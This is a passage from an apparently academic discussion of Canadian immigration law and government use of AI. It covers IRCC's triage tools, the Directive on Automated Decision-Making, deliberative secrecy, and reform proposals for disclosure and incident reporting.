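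A harder objection is that Parliament may not want to write such a law. It has just narrowed refugee claimants' access to the IRB, and a government with a large backlog will not welcome a new ground of challenge. A weak statute could also be worse than none if a court read it as a complete list of what applicants are entitled to know. That risk calls for careful drafting, but it does not justify the present arrangement, in which applicants cannot enforce the strongest promises made to them.

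Tao's thesis follows the practice it recommends. Its preface states that ChatGPT helped to explain technical terms in plain language and to draft the AI notice itself, and that Tao reviewed the output and takes responsibility for the work. This is more than the IRB requires, because the tribunal lets parties choose whether to name the software and its purpose.

### Daly: the secrecy of deliberation

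Paul Daly, the administrative law scholar who wrote that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all", thinks the courts' position follows from an ordinary rule. Writing on Administrative Law Matters, he connects *Mehrara* to deliberative secrecy, the general rule that courts do not look into a decision-maker's internal deliberations without some reason to suspect unlawfulness. He concludes that judicial review is not the best way to learn about the government's technology, and that critics should put more effort into access-to-information requests and changing the law.

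The record mostly supports him. The Auditor General's office learned more about the spouse tool in one audit than applicants have learned about any tool in court. Litigation is a poor way to get documents, but it has led officials to describe Chinook under oath.

Deliberative secrecy also fits an officer's working notes better than it fits complexity ratings or generated summaries. Working notes record the officer's thinking, and officers who feared that a judge would read every passing doubt might stop writing them down. Software produced the complexity rating before the officer opened the file, when nobody was deliberating. A generated summary is closer to a document that an assistant prepared.

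IRCC says that sorting is not part of the decision. If that is right, the department cannot easily claim that the sorting result is secret because it belongs to the officer's deliberations. Its best remaining argument is probably that a document with no part in the decision is irrelevant to a judge reviewing that decision. But the government weakens that argument in its own guide by treating sorting by machine-defined complexity as part of the process.

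Lawyers' drafts and research are normally confidential, but the Federal Court still requires them to disclose when they used AI to write a document, though not to hand over their prompts or earlier drafts. A similar notice from an officer would disclose that an AI summary existed without revealing what the officer thought of it. Deliberative secrecy is therefore a reason to limit what officials must disclose, but it does not justify complete silence.

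Access requests are an incomplete substitute because they cannot recover a spreadsheet that IRCC has already deleted. Changing the law is the more promising of Daly's two suggestions. In Administrative Law Matters' *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, he lists legislation, soft law and judicial review as the ways to make officials account for automated decisions. Immigration applicants in Canada have soft law in the Directive and judicial review in the Federal Court, but they lack legislation, so Daly's and Tao's positions are close on this point.

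### Scassa: the people the Directive left out

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has a different complaint, about whom the Directive protects. Her article *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021) examined how the Directive fits into administrative law. A draft government review cited the article and warned that the Directive's narrow scope "risks damaging public trust", according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*. The Directive then covered services to outside clients but not the government's treatment of its own staff. Scassa told The Logic that she had seen this as a problem from the beginning, and questioned why fairness rules should apply to one group and not the other.

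The Government of Canada acted on that criticism in its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, performance management and employee security screening.

The change did little for visa applicants, because the Directive already covered decisions about them. They face smaller gaps, such as the exemption for older software and IRCC's narrow reading of which triage tools need an assessment.

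In an early critique, *To Err Is Human, to Audit Divine*, Michael Karanicolas called the Directive's transparency provisions a "game-changer" for public debate, but proposed a wider scope and a proper complaints procedure. The government has widened the scope, but applicants still have nobody to complain to when a department ignores the rules. For someone like Joy, this matters more than extending the Directive to another category of software.

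### Different duties for advocates and officials

There is a good argument that governments should have to disclose more than parties. A party's filings are meant to persuade, but the other side will challenge them and a decision-maker will weigh them. An officer uses public power over someone who cannot refuse to take part and has no comparable way to check the officer's work. On this view, a party need only declare its use of AI, while the government owes reasons, fair methods and evidence that its systems treat people equally.

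This explains much of the table. Asking Joy to test her chatbot for bias against nationalities would make no sense, because she has only one case. A line at the bottom of each IRCC letter would not help the Haitian couples, because only published results could show the pattern.

The argument fails when an official uses AI to write. Generating a statement about what an applicant's evidence contains is the same kind of act as generating one about what a court decided. In both cases, somebody will rely on the statement, and it may be false, as the job duties in Kémy Adé's refusal letter were.

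If officials' greater power justifies treating them differently from lawyers, it should lead to stricter checks on what they write, but at present the checks are looser. An officer's text may settle whether a family can live together, while a lawyer can only ask for a result. Officials still have some claim to lighter treatment, because they write far more letters than any lawyer does and a judge can overturn a bad refusal.

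### Proposals for reform

Immigration lawyers have made the most specific proposals. Bellissimo (2026), in *Drawing the Line*, asks for legislative standards for automated decision-support systems, independent audits with public findings, and consultation with lawyers, technologists, privacy experts and affected communities before IRCC designs a tool. He describes a long-running conflict between "operational secrecy" and "legal accountability", and says the test should be whether a system influences an officer's reasoning, not whether it meets a definition of AI.

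That test would cover Chinook and the generated notes that IRCC gives its officers. It would also be harder to apply than he suggests, because almost anything on an officer's screen can influence reasoning, including the order of the columns. A statute would need to list the functions it covers, such as sorting, summarizing and suggesting reasons. Otherwise, people would argue about what counts as influence instead of what counts as AI.

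Bellissimo credits IRCC for its 2026 AI strategy. The department has promised in writing that software will not refuse applications, and it would have to explain abandoning that standard. He also finds some themes from the Canadian Bar Association's *100 Recommendations* in the strategy, including clearer communication with applicants, better disclosure and possibly a dedicated oversight function. But he does not accept a policy as a replacement for a law or an outside auditor.

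The association made a different proposal in October 2026, when its privacy and intellectual property lawyers answered a federal consultation on AI transparency, as CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) reports. They would require disclosure only where people would take AI-made or AI-altered content as authentic. They oppose labelling every use of AI, and would not require disclosure where AI helped to produce content without changing what it represents. They also want people to know when they are dealing with AI in public services and other settings where their rights are at stake.

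The association wrote these recommendations for AI in general, not for tribunals. Applied to immigration cases, they would ease the Federal Court's rule, since a legal argument that a lawyer has checked and adopted is still the lawyer's argument. They would support strict treatment of an altered photograph or a witness statement that a chatbot wrote. They would also favour disclosure by IRCC, because a refused spouse is dealing with a public service that has power over her rights. The proposal therefore conflicts less with the immigration lawyers' request for detailed case notes than it first appears to.

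The same submission recommends a coordinated system for reporting AI incidents, with a threshold high enough to exclude trivial reports. IRCC has promised to share its failures openly but has no published procedure for doing so. Under an incident-reporting system, the department itself would have had to report Adé's letter, and other applicants whose summaries came from the same tool could have asked for a review.
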